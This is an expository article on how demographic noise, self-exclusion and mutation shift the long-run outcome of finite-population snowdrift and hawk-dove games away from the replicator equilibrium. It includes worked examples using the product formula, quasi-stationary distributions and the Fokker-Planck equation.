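# Finite-population noise in evolutionary games: how far it moves the outcome from the replicator equilibrium

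## The game, the replicator equation and the finite population

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into biology in the 1970s. Successful strategies leave more offspring or attract more imitators, and so become more common. The standard tool is the replicator equation, a differential equation for the share of the population that plays each strategy. It assumes a population so large that chance averages out. Real and simulated populations are finite, and their births, deaths and acts of imitation happen one at a time and partly at random. Biologists call this randomness demographic noise. It can make a population of a hundred settle away from the equilibrium that the replicator equation predicts. How far away it settles, and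 on which side, depends on the game, the population size and the exact rule by which individuals reproduce or imitate.

### The snowdrift game

*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the story behind the game's name. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift, and each can get out and shovel (cooperate) or stay in the car (defect). Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road costs c in total. If both shovel, they split the work. If only one does, both still get home, but the shoveller bears the whole cost. If neither does, neither gets home.

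| Encounter | Symbol | Payoff | b = 3, c = 1 | b = 6, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | R | b − c/2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cooperator meets defector | S | b − c | 2 | 2 |
| Defector meets cooperator | T | b | 3 | 6 |
| Defector meets defector | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as b > c > 0, the best reply is the opposite of what the other driver does. A driver does better to stay in the car if the other shovels (getting b rather than b − c/2) and to shovel if the other stays put (getting b − c rather than 0). Each strategy therefore does well when it is rare and can invade a population of the other, as Doebeli and Hauert (2005) point out in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*. If c rises above b but stays below 2b, shovelling alone leaves a driver worse off than staying in the car, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where defection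 is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Suppose now that a share x of a very large population cooperates and that everyone meets opponents at random. A cooperator earns π_C = Rx + S(1 − x) on average, and a defector earns π_D = Tx + P(1 − x). Subtracting one from the other gives

π_C − π_D = (S − P) − Gx = G(x* − x), with G = S + T − R − P and x* = (S − P)/G.

The replicator equilibrium is the share x* at which both strategies earn the same. For the snowdrift payoffs, G = b − c/2, so x* = (b − c)/(b − c/2), which Doebeli and Hauert write as 1 − c/(2b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, G is 2.5 and x* is 0.8. With b = 6 and c = 4, G is 4 and x* is 0.5. At both equilibria, players earn less than they would if everyone cooperated, 2.4 instead of 2.5 in the first example and 3 instead of 4 in the second.

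Biologists mostly know this game as hawk-dove. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk takes it from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight, which leaves them with (V − C)/2 each on average, where C > V is the cost of losing a fight. The stable share of hawks is V/C, the formula in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026). Doves correspond to cooperators in the snowdrift game. Subtracting b − c from all four snowdrift payoffs and setting V = c and C = 2b − c gives exactly the hawk-dove payoffs. In the first example, the resource is then worth 1 and losing a fight costs 5, so the stable share of hawks is one fifth. Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change which strategy earns more, so x* stays the same, but it can change the effect of noise under two of the three update rules below.

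### Why the equilibrium is stable

The replicator equation makes the per-head growth rate of a strategy equal to its payoff minus the population average. For cooperators that means dx/dt = x(π_C − π̄), where π̄ is the average payoff over the whole population. Since π_C − π̄ = (1 − x)(π_C − π_D), the equation for the snowdrift game is

dx/dt = G x(1 − x)(x* − x).

The share of cooperators does not change at 0, x* or 1. It rises between 0 and x*, where all the factors are positive, and falls between x* and 1, where the last factor is negative, so every mixed population moves towards x*. Close to x*, a small displacement u obeys du/dt ≈ −G x*(1 − x*) u and decays exponentially, at rate 0.4 in the first example and 1 in the second. The equilibria at 0 and 1 are unstable because a few defectors among cooperators multiply at rate T − R, a few cooperators among defectors multiply at rate S − P,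 and both differences are positive in a snowdrift game. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, classify all two-strategy games by the signs of these differences. If both were negative, x* would be unstable and the population would move away from it to 0 or 1.

### A population of N individuals

Let the population have N members, i of them cooperators, so that the fraction of cooperators is x = i/N. N is fixed, although real populations rarely stay the same size. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm gives every individual a random alarm clock. The clocks ring independently, with exponentially distributed waiting times, and here each rings on average once per generation, so a generation contains about N rings. When a clock rings, its owner may change strategy, so i rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. The probabilities depend only on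 the current i, so the model is a Markov jump process.

An update rule supplies the odds. Under the linear pairwise comparison rule, the owner of the ringing clock picks a random member of the population as a model and copies the model's strategy with probability

1/2 + (w/2) × (model's payoff − own payoff).

The number w is the selection strength. At w = 0, an individual copies the other strategy with probability 1/2, whatever the payoffs. As w grows, payoffs influence the choice more, but individuals still sometimes copy a strategy that earns less than their own. The largest gap between π_C and π_D is 2 in both examples, so w cannot exceed 1/2 if the formula is to stay between 0 and 1.

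For i to go up, the clock's owner must be a defector (probability 1 − x), the model a cooperator (probability x), and the copying must happen. For i to go down the roles reverse. Hence

p_up = x(1 − x)[1/2 + (w/2)(π_C − π_D)]

p_down = x(1 − x)[1/2 − (w/2)(π_C − π_D)].

Two functions of x summarise the process. The expected change A(x) is the mean change in x per generation, and the variance rate B(x) is N times the variance of that change, both taken as rates at the current x. Every successful update moves x by 1/N, and N clocks ring per generation. The mean change is therefore N × (1/N) × (p_up − p_down), and the variance is N × (1/N²) × (p_up + p_down). The factors of N cancel in A, and the N in the definition of B removes the one that is left there:

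A(x) = p_up − p_down = w x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D) = g x(1 − x)(x* − x), with g = wG

B(x) = p_up + p_down = x(1 − x).

A is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, slowed by the factor w. B does not depend on the payoffs, because whatever they add to the chance of a step up they subtract from the chance of a step down. A is slightly inaccurate because players cannot play against themselves, which makes the true average payoffs in a finite population differ from π_C and π_D by terms of order 1/N.

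Take b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, so that g = 0.25, and a population of 100 with 70 cooperators. Cooperators' payoff is higher by 0.25. A defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.5125, and a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.4875. A is 0.00525 per generation, or about half a cooperator. The random scatter over the same generation has a standard deviation of √(0.21/100), or about 4.6 cooperators, so noise outweighs selection in a single generation. The effect of selection shows over many generations because its small pushes all go the same way, while the random steps largely cancel. In a population of 10,000, the push is 52 cooperators per generation and the scatter is 46, so the direction of movement is visible after a few generations.

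The word "drift" has opposite meanings in the literature. Physicists use it for A and biologists for the random scatter that B measures, a confusion Traulsen and Hauert warn about. Demographic noise affects each individual independently, whereas environmental noise is a random shock to the payoffs that affects everyone at once. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies environmental noise.

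### The Moran and Wright-Fisher rules

Pairwise comparison models imitation, while the Moran rule, which comes from population genetics, models birth and death. Each individual has fitness 1 − w + wπ, where w is the weight given to its payoff π relative to a background value of 1. At each step, one individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. The Wright-Fisher rule replaces the whole population at once. Everyone produces a large number of offspring in proportion to fitness, and a random sample of N of them forms the next generation, so the number of cooperators can change by any amount in one step.

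The same calculation as before gives A and B for these rules, with f̄ for the average fitness in the population.

| Update rule | One step | A(x) | B(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | One individual may copy another | g x(1 − x)(x* − x) | x(1 − x) |
| Moran | One birth and one death | g x(1 − x)(x* − x)/f̄ | about 2x(1 − x) |
| Wright-Fisher | A whole new generation | g x(1 − x)(x* − x)/f̄ | about x(1 − x) |

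The approximate values hold for weak selection, though the Moran value is exact at x*. The Moran rule is twice as noisy as pairwise comparison because a cooperator's birth paired with a defector's death always changes the count, while a pairwise comparison between a cooperator and a defector leaves it unchanged roughly half the time. Two simulations with the same game, N and w can therefore have quite different amounts of noise relative to selection, and anyone comparing published results across update rules has to allow for this.

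The snowdrift and hawk-dove versions behave differently under the Moran rule because it divides by average fitness, f̄. In the first example, each hawk-dove payoff is 2 lower than the corresponding snowdrift payoff, so with w = 0.1 the average fitness at equilibrium is 0.94 for hawk-dove and 1.14 for snowdrift. The pull back to x* is therefore about a fifth stronger in the hawk-dove version, with the same B. Pairwise comparison uses only payoff differences, so the two versions behave identically under that rule.

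Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, worked out which deterministic equation belongs to which rule. They wrote down how the probability of each state changes from one step to the next and expanded the result in powers of 1/N. The leading term contains A and the next one contains B/N, which vanishes as N goes to infinity and leaves dx/dt = A(x). For pairwise comparison this is the replicator equation. (Their version of the rule divides the payoff difference by its largest possible value, so their w is the w used here multiplied by that value.) For the Moran rule it is the adjusted replicator equation, which Maynard Smith had proposed in 1982:

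dx/dt = x(π_C − π̄)/(Γ + π̄), with Γ = (1 − w)/w.

The extra denominator changes the speed of the dynamics but not the rest points. Maynard Smith had asked which of the two equations better describes evolution. On this analysis, the answer depends on the update rule.

Traulsen and colleagues also checked the approach to the limit by simulating a prisoner's dilemma that starts with 10% defectors. At the time when the deterministic equation predicts 50% defectors, they measured the variance across a million runs and the difference between the runs' average and the prediction. Both shrank in proportion to 1/N. A variance of order 1/N means that a single run typically misses the prediction by an amount of order 1/√N. At N = 10,000, the error is of the order of one in a hundred for a single run and one in ten thousand for the average. However, the population was still changing when they measured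 it, and the game has no mixed equilibrium, so the result does not show where the long-run average lies in a snowdrift game.

The choice of rule matters more with two populations playing against each other, because the denominator can speed up one population relative to the other and so change the path they follow. Traulsen and colleagues studied Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, a cyclic game between males and females. Under the Moran rule, the game's mixed equilibrium attracts the populations only above a critical size, but under pairwise comparison they spiral away from it at every finite size.

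### Finite time and infinite time

Theorems that go back to Kurtz's work of 1970 and 1971 connect the random process to its deterministic equation. In Sandholm's version for games, the probability that the whole path stays within a fixed tolerance of the deterministic solution, throughout a fixed length of time, tends to one as N grows. The reason is the law of large numbers. When N is large, even a short interval contains many random updates with nearly the same odds, so the total change over the interval is close to its expected value. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, showed that the probability of straying beyond the tolerance has an upper bound that falls exponentially with N.

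Kurtz's results also give the typical size of the deviation. *Convergence to equilibrium for density dependent Markov jump processes* (Barbour, Brightwell and Luczak, 2025) summarises them as showing that the gap between path and solution, multiplied by √N, is approximately Gaussian, so a population a hundred times larger has deviations ten times smaller. *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (Prodhomme, 2020) gives a general formula for the spread around a stable equilibrium. With two strategies, it reduces to a variance of B(x*)/(2N|A′(x*)|), where A′ is the slope of A. Under pairwise comparison, B(x*) is x*(1 − x*) and the slope is −g x*(1 − x*), so the variance is 1/(2gN).

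With g = 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.014 at N = 10,000 and 0.14 at N = 100. In the first example x* is 0.8, so a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.14 would extend well past the maximum frequency of 1. Whether a population counts as large depends on gN, not just N, so a population of 100 is small under weak selection.

The theorem also covers only a length of time fixed before N grows. Prodhomme notes that in Kurtz's original construction, the constant in the error bound grows exponentially with the time covered. Near a stable equilibrium, A keeps pulling the population back before errors can build up, and Prodhomme proved that the Gaussian description then holds for times that grow faster than any power of N. Barbour and colleagues found that a population starting away from x* reaches this regime after a time that grows only with the logarithm of N. For the first example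 with w = 0.1, their formula gives 12.5 ln N generations plus a constant that depends on the starting point, which is 115 generations plus the constant for N = 10,000.

Under pure imitation, nobody can copy a strategy that nobody plays, so a population of all cooperators or all defectors can never change again. A population of 100 with 80 cooperators would get stuck if twenty defectors in a row became cooperators. The probability of such a run is tiny but positive, so given unlimited time the population will eventually reach one end or the other. The replicator equation predicts 80% cooperators for all time, while the finite population ends up at 0% or 100%, after a wait that grows exponentially with N. Both results are correct because the first takes N to infinity before time, and the second takes time to infinity first.

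Mutation keeps the population from getting stuck permanently with everyone playing the same strategy, but when mutation is rare, the population can still spend most of its time in such a uniform state. Sandholm gives an example, based on work by Binmore and Samuelson, of a snowdrift-type game with x* = 2/3, in which 100 players imitate successful opponents and also switch at random at a small rate ε. With ε = 0.1, the long-run distribution is a broad hump that peaks at 0.64. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the hump peaks at 0.68, and the population spends 4.6% of its time in one uniform state. With ε = 10⁻⁷, it spends 83% of its time there. If N goes to infinity first and ε to zero afterwards, the distribution concentrates at 2/3; in the opposite order, it concentrates at the uniform state. Sandholm thinks the first order is more likely to be relevant in economics, where people fairly often switch strategies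 for no good reason, but leaves the question open for biology, where mutation can be very rare.

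## Correcting the deterministic prediction before measuring noise

Part of the gap between a finite simulation and x* is not due to chance. The replicator equation assumes that everyone faces the same mix of opponents and that nobody changes strategy by mutation. In most simulations, players can't play against themselves, and many simulations include mutation. Both features alter the expected change A(x), so their effects would remain if the randomness were averaged out. The corrected equilibrium is the share at which A(x), with these features included, is zero. Any shift caused by noise has to be measured from this corrected equilibrium.

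### Players do not play themselves

In a population with i cooperators, a defector can meet i cooperators, but a cooperator can meet only i − 1, because it is one of the i. If everyone plays everyone else once, the average payoffs are

π_C = [R(i − 1) + S(N − i)]/(N − 1)

π_D = [Ti + P(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1).

Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by N − 1 gives

(N − 1)(π_C − π_D) = N(S − P) − (R − P) − Gi.

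The two strategies therefore earn the same when i = Nx* − (R − P)/G, which is a share of

x* − (R − P)/(NG).

In the snowdrift game, R − P and G both equal b − c/2, so the corrected equilibrium is x* − 1/N for every b and c. This is one cooperator fewer than the replicator equation predicts, whatever the population size. With b = 3, c = 1 and ten players, x* corresponds to eight cooperators, but payoffs are equal at seven, where each cooperator earns 6 × 2.5 + 3 × 2 = 21 from its nine games and each defector earns 7 × 3 = 21.

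The sign follows from what each player loses when it no longer counts as its own opponent. A cooperator loses a payoff of R and a defector loses only P, so self-exclusion hurts whichever strategy does better against itself. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, similarly shows that when two strategies would earn equal payoffs in an infinite population, the one with the lower payoff against itself wins in a finite population.

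Hawks do badly against each other, so in hawk-dove the correction raises the hawk share. In the version used in Ficici and Pollack's *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, a hawk earns −25 against a hawk and 50 against a dove, while a dove earns 0 against a hawk and 15 against a dove. With hawk as the first strategy, G is 50 + 0 + 25 − 15 = 60 and x* is 35/60, or 7/12. The difference between the two self-payoffs is −40, so the corrected hawk share is 7/12 + 2/(3N). The shift would be 1/N if two doves split the 50 evenly, as in the V and C version of the game. For 60 players, the correction raises the predicted number of hawks from 35 to 35⅔. Ficici and Pollack point out that earlier simulations of this game were tested against 7/12 instead of the corrected share.

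Two thirds of a hawk is a small correction, but (R − P)/G can be much larger when G is small. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give an example with R = 1.9, S = 1.1, T = 2 and P = 1. Here x* is 1/2 and G is 0.2, so the correction is 4.5 individuals. In a population of ten or fewer, the second strategy earns more at every possible mix, so the stable mixture that the replicator equation predicts doesn't exist.

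The effect of noise on the average typically shrinks as 1/N, as the self-exclusion correction does, so increasing the population size doesn't help to tell them apart. Changing the selection strength w does, because weaker selection increases the effect of noise but leaves the correction unchanged. It also helps to check the code, because no correction is needed if the program computes payoffs directly from the share x, which amounts to letting players play themselves. Ficici and Pollack chose this method deliberately in their simulations and describe it as common in coevolutionary algorithms. If players meet only a few opponents, it also matters whether the two individuals being compared play each other. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) treats this case.

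### What Riley and Schaffer concluded

Self-exclusion first became a problem for the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Maynard Smith's definition requires that no mutant earn more against the strategy than the strategy earns against itself. If a mutant earns the same, the strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against other mutants. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 1, "cooperate with probability 0.8" satisfies both conditions.

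Riley showed in 1979 that a strategy can pass this test and still be open to invasion in a finite population. In a population of 99 residents who cooperate with probability 0.8 and one mutant who always defects, the mutant plays only residents and earns 2.4 on average, as any strategy would against them. Each resident also averages 2.4 in its 98 games against other residents, but only 1.6 in its game against the mutant, for an overall average of about 2.392. Defecting doesn't raise the mutant's own payoff, but it slightly lowers the residents' average payoff, so selection favors the mutant. As Ficici and Pollack recount, Riley also showed that an uninvadable strategy exists when players can condition their behavior on some asymmetric information.

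Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, changed the definition instead, so that a stable strategy has to hold its own relative to its competitors. The new equilibrium follows from a small deviation. Suppose that the residents cooperate with probability p and a mutant cooperates slightly more often, by δ. The mutant's payoff changes by δG(x* − p). Each resident's payoff changes by δ[(T − P) − Gp]/(N − 1), since only one of its N − 1 opponents is the mutant. Setting the two changes equal gives

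p = x* − (T − S)/((N − 2)G).

For the snowdrift payoffs, T − S is c, and with b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100 the probability of cooperating is 0.796. A player could still raise its own payoff by cooperating more, but it would raise every competitor's payoff by the same amount. Schaffer calls withholding this extra cooperation "spiteful" and found that spite becomes stronger as the population shrinks. In hawk-dove, it means playing hawk more often. Schaffer also showed that in games with two pure strategies, the mixed ESS is stable against any single type of mutant, though two types arriving together may invade.

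Schaffer's value of 0.796 is the probability of cooperating when every individual randomises. Self-exclusion gives 0.79 for the same population, which is the share of pure cooperators at which cooperators and defectors earn the same. A simulation in which each individual has a fixed strategy should be compared with 0.79.

*Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) applies a newer definition, ESS_N, under weak selection. ESS_N combines Schaffer's comparison of a lone mutant with the residents and a second condition, that the mutant must be less likely to take over the population than it would be without selection, when its chance is 1/N. Molina and Earn (2021) explain that both conditions are needed because selection can work against a mutant while it is rare and still favour its eventual takeover.

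In hawk-dove and the snowdrift game these corrections vanish as N grows, but in some games they don't. In Neill's example, a mutant and a resident both earn 2 against residents, while against a mutant a resident earns 0 and another mutant earns −1. An infinite population of residents is stable, but in a finite population of any size, mutants have the advantage until there are three of them. Three individuals in a million are a negligible share, but they can matter if a second kind of mutant arrives. Neill extends the example with two kinds of mutant that each earn 1,000 from meeting the other, and together they displace the residents.

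### Mutation

Suppose that when an individual's clock rings, it picks a strategy by tossing a fair coin with probability u and otherwise follows the usual update rule. A defector then becomes a cooperator by mutation at rate u(1 − x)/2, and a cooperator becomes a defector at rate ux/2. The difference is u(1/2 − x), so for small u under pairwise comparison

A(x) = g x(1 − x)(x* − x) + u(1/2 − x).

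Strictly, the first term should carry a factor of 1 − u. The added term pulls the population towards an even split, so the corrected equilibrium lies between x* and 1/2, where selection and mutation balance. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.2, so that x* = 0.8 and g = 0.5, a mutation rate of u = 0.01 lowers the equilibrium to about 0.77. At that share, selection adds cooperators and mutation removes them at the same rate, 0.0027 per generation.

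The shift caused by mutation does not depend on population size. At N = 10,000, mutation still moves the equilibrium by 0.03, while self-exclusion moves it by 0.0001. At N = 100, the two together lower it to 0.76, so a simulation could average four cooperators below x* even without noise.

The ratio of u to g does matter. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* describes the effect of mutation in hawk-dove as a small shift of the stable equilibrium. This is accurate when selection is much stronger than mutation. If w in the example above falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and u stays at 0.01, the equilibrium drops to about 0.66. The effect can be larger in other games. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, studied a prisoner's dilemma, for which the replicator equation predicts no cooperators. With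 mutation and a population of 10,000, the stable share of cooperators was about 14% at w = 0.2 and 47% at w = 0.01.

Published mutation rates are not all comparable, because papers define "mutation" in two ways. In *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008), a mutant adopts one of the two strategies at random, as above, so half of all mutations change nothing. In the 2006 paper, mutants always switch strategy. Without selection, switching gives the term u(1 − 2x), which is twice as strong as the term for random choice. The same term appears in *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates*. With x* = 0.8, g = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the equilibrium is about 0.75 if mutants always switch and 0.77 if they choose at random.

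The correction helps little when mutations are so rare that the population is usually uniform, as in Sandholm's example. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2012) warn in *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* that describing a population by a smooth expected change plus noise breaks down when the mutation rate u is much smaller than 1/N.

### Which strategy is more common

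For one question about the long-run average there is an exact answer that includes the noise. Antal and colleagues proved that, with equal mutation rates in both directions, cooperators are on average the more abundant strategy if and only if

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2).

The proof uses a symmetry between i and N − i cooperators. With self-exclusion, the payoff difference π_C − π_D is linear in i, so its values at i and N − i cooperators have the same sum for every i. That sum is the left side of the condition minus the right side, divided by N − 1. If it is zero, cooperators have the same advantage at i that defectors have at N − i. The chance of gaining a cooperator when there are i cooperators then equals the chance of gaining a defector when there are i defectors, so the long-run distribution is symmetric around one half. Raising R or S makes gaining a cooperator more likely and losing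 one less likely, which increases the average share of cooperators. Raising T or P has the opposite effect.

In a game with a stable mixture, the condition is that the equal-payoff share, x* − (R − P)/(NG), is above one half. For the snowdrift game, this means x* > 1/2 + 1/N. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators are more abundant than defectors in any population of four or more.

With b = 6 and c = 4, the left side is 4(N − 2) + 2N = 6N − 8 and the right side is 6N. Defectors are therefore more abundant at every N, even though the replicator equation predicts an even split. Antal and colleagues also worked out the case in which players can play themselves. The condition then becomes R + S > T + P, and both sides equal 6. The two strategies tie even though the population size and noise are the same, so the defectors' lead comes entirely from excluding self-play.

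Which strategy is more abundant can also change as the population grows. In an example from the same paper, R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1, which gives x* = 2/3. The second strategy is more abundant in populations of 17 or fewer, the two are equally abundant at 18, and the first is more abundant at 19 or more.

The theorem covers any process in which i changes by at most one per step, payoffs from different games add up, and the two strategies are treated alike except for the difference between their payoffs. Pairwise comparison and the Moran rule with fitness exponential in payoff both qualify at any mutation rate and selection strength. The Moran rule with fitness 1 − w + wπ qualifies only under weak selection, because its probabilities depend on the ratio of the two fitnesses. The theorem does not cover games with more than two players, and *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary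 Games* shows that in such games the more abundant strategy can change with the strength of selection and the choice of imitation rule. The theorem determines only whether the average is above or below one half, not how far it is from one half.

### Checks before attributing a shift to noise

1. Find out whether players can play themselves. If they can't, and everyone plays everyone else, replace x* with x* − (R − P)/(NG).
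2. Find out what a mutation does. Add u(1/2 − x) to A(x) if mutants choose at random, or u(1 − 2x) if they always switch, and solve A(x) = 0 numerically.
3. Confirm that the update rule has x* as a stable rest point in an infinite population. Truncation selection, which replaces the worst-scoring part of the population with copies of the best, does not: Ficici and Pollack show that it can turn even an infinite hawk-dove population into all hawks.
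4. Run any significance test against the corrected equilibrium. With enough runs, a test against x* will report a significant deviation even if noise has no effect on the average.
5. Where the abundance condition applies, check that the simulated average falls on the correct side of one half. If it clearly doesn't, suspect a bug or a run that is too short.

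## Computing the long-run distribution and choosing what to compare

The share of cooperators in a finite population never settles at one value, so any single number compared with x* has to summarise a distribution. Different summaries can give very different values. The table lists them for a four-player snowdrift game with b = 6, c = 4 and w = 0.1. Players cannot play themselves, and in the rows with mutation they pick a strategy at random in a tenth of their updates.

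| Quantity | Question it answers | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equilibrium x* | Where would an infinite population without mutation settle? | 0.5 |
| Corrected equilibrium | Where is the expected change zero, given self-exclusion and mutation? | 0.352 |
| Mean of the stationary distribution | What is the average over a very long run? | 0.386 |
| Peak of the stationary distribution | Which state is the most common? | 0 |
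| Mean of the quasi-stationary distribution, without mutation | What is the average while both strategies survive? | 0.478 |

Most simulation papers report the mean. This is the right choice for questions about totals, such as how much cooperation a population produces over time, but the population may rarely be near the mean. In this example, all four players use the same strategy 61% of the time.

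A peak in the stationary distribution marks a state that the population lingers around, so it is the closest counterpart to a stable equilibrium. Harper and Fryer (2013), in *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations*, found that for Moran and Wright-Fisher processes with mutation, the local peaks match the evolutionarily stable states of the classical theory when the population is large. A population of four is too small for this match, and its highest peak is at zero cooperators.

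With mutation, the stationary distribution gives the share of time the population spends in each state. Without mutation, it puts all its weight on the two absorbing states, so the quasi-stationary distribution is needed to describe the mixture before absorption.

### The product formula

Under pairwise comparison and the Moran rule, the number of cooperators i changes by at most one per update. A population that has gone from i to i + 1 must come back down before it can make the same move again. Over a long run, the two moves are therefore equally frequent. With q_i for the long-run probability of i cooperators,

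q_i p_up(i) = q_{i+1} p_down(i + 1).

Each probability follows from the one below it, and chaining the steps together gives the product formula:

q_i = q_0 × [p_up(0)/p_down(1)] × [p_up(1)/p_down(2)] × … × [p_up(i − 1)/p_down(i)].

The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes q_0. The formula is exact for any population size, selection strength and mutation rate above zero. It fails for the Wright-Fisher rule because the population can jump from i to i + 5 and return by a different route.

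In the four-player example, a focal player chosen at random picks a strategy by tossing a fair coin with probability u = 0.1. Otherwise it compares itself with one of the other three players and copies that player with the usual probability. Hence

p_up(i) = [(4 − i)/4] × [u/2 + (1 − u)(i/3)(1/2 + (w/2)(π_C − π_D))]

p_down(i) = (i/4) × [u/2 + (1 − u)((4 − i)/3)(1/2 − (w/2)(π_C − π_D))].

With two cooperators, each cooperator plays one cooperator and two defectors and averages (4 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2.67. Each defector plays two cooperators and one defector and averages (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4. The difference is −1.33, so p_up is 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.6 × 0.433) = 0.155 and p_down is 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.6 × 0.567) = 0.195. The other rows work in the same way.

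| Cooperators | π_C − π_D | p_up | p_down | q_i/q_0 | q_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.050 | 0 | 1 | 0.404 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.400 | 0.162 |
| 2 | −1.33 | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.308 | 0.124 |
| 3 | −2.67 | 0.095 | 0.180 | 0.265 | 0.107 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 0.050 | 0.503 | 0.203 |

The ratios in the fifth column add up to 2.476, and dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities. The mean is 1.544 cooperators out of four, or a fraction of 0.386.

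This average is 0.034 above 0.352, the equilibrium with self-exclusion and mutation but no noise, so noise increases cooperation. The average is also 0.114 below x*, so comparing it with x* would wrongly suggest that noise reduces cooperation.

The peaks at the two ends come mostly from the low mutation rate. Without selection (w = 0), the formula makes all five states equally likely at u = 1/4. For a population of N under this rule, the corresponding threshold is u = 1/N. Below it, the population loses strategies faster than mutation brings them back, and the uniform states are the most common. Traulsen and colleagues (2006) found a similar threshold of 1/(N + 2) for the Moran rule with mutants that always switch. In their prisoner's dilemma with u = 0.01 and w = 0.2, the peak was at no cooperators for N = 50, where the threshold is 0.019, and at a mixed state for N = 10,000.

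Claussen and Traulsen (2004), in *Non-Gaussian fluctuations arising from finite populations*, worked out the product for the Moran rule in any two-strategy game, with mutation only in the uniform states. Their simplest case is a good test for code. Each player earns 1 against the other strategy and 0 against its own, and w = 1. The chance of a step up is then (N − i)/(2N), the chance of a step down is i/(2N), and the distribution is binomial, like the number of heads in N coin tosses. For a prisoner's dilemma with N = 100, the probabilities fell off from the peak much more slowly than in a normal distribution, so a mean and a standard deviation describe that case poorly.

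### The quasi-stationary distribution

Without mutation, write the transition probabilities as a matrix and delete the rows and columns for the two uniform states. For the four-player game this leaves a matrix Q for one, two and three cooperators:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.667 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.750 |

The first and last rows add up to less than one, because from there the population can reach a uniform state. Start with any probabilities for the three states, written as a row vector v. Multiplying v by Q gives the probabilities after one update, with a total slightly below one because some populations have lost a strategy. Divide by the total and repeat. The numbers settle down to a vector that satisfies

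vQ = λv,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q. This v is the quasi-stationary distribution, and λ is the probability that a population in it keeps both strategies through the next update. The vector has to multiply Q from the left. Many software routines return right eigenvectors by default, which give a different and incorrect answer.

For this game, v is (0.369, 0.348, 0.283), with a mean share of 0.478, and λ is 0.928. The mixture therefore lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.928), or about 14, updates. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) uses the same relation for large populations, where the mean time to fixation is the inverse of the rate at which the quasi-stationary state decays.

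The quasi-stationary distribution exists and is unique if the population can get from any mixed state to any other without passing through a uniform one, and does not cycle between states with a fixed period (Darroch and Seneta 1965, cited in *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, 2011). Pairwise comparison meets both conditions. The distribution is useful only if the mixture lasts much longer than the effect of the starting state takes to fade. With four players the difference is small, since the mixture lasts about 14 updates and the effect of the starting state takes about five to fade. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) describes a more favourable case, in which the population is large, x* is far from 0 and 1, and the lifetime of the mixture grows exponentially with N.

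Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, use a different distribution for the same purpose. They remove the absorbing states, so the last player of a strategy never disappears, and leave the other step probabilities unchanged. The product formula then applies directly. For the four-player game it gives (0.441, 0.292, 0.266), with a mean of 0.456. These are the fractions of time before fixation that populations starting with a single cooperator or a single defector spend in each state. The eigenvector instead gives the distribution for populations in which both strategies have survived for a long time. The two distributions nearly coincide in large populations with a stable mixture, but papers on small populations should state which one they use.

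The eigenvector method also works when states do not form a line. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) applies it to the Battle of the Sexes, which has four absorbing states. The paper merges these states and the boundary states that lead only to them into one, then computes the leading eigenvector for the remaining states.

### The Fokker-Planck equation

For large N, a smooth density ρ(x, t) can replace the list of probabilities. Keeping the first two terms of the 1/N expansion that led to the replicator equation gives the Fokker-Planck equation:

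∂ρ/∂t = −∂(Aρ)/∂x + (1/2N) ∂²(Bρ)/∂x².

The first term carries the density along with the expected change A, and the second spreads it out at a speed that depends on the variance rate B. In the long run the two flows cancel at every x, so that Aρ = (1/2N) d(Bρ)/dx. The solution is

ρ(x) = (constant/B(x)) × exp(2N ∫ A/B dx).

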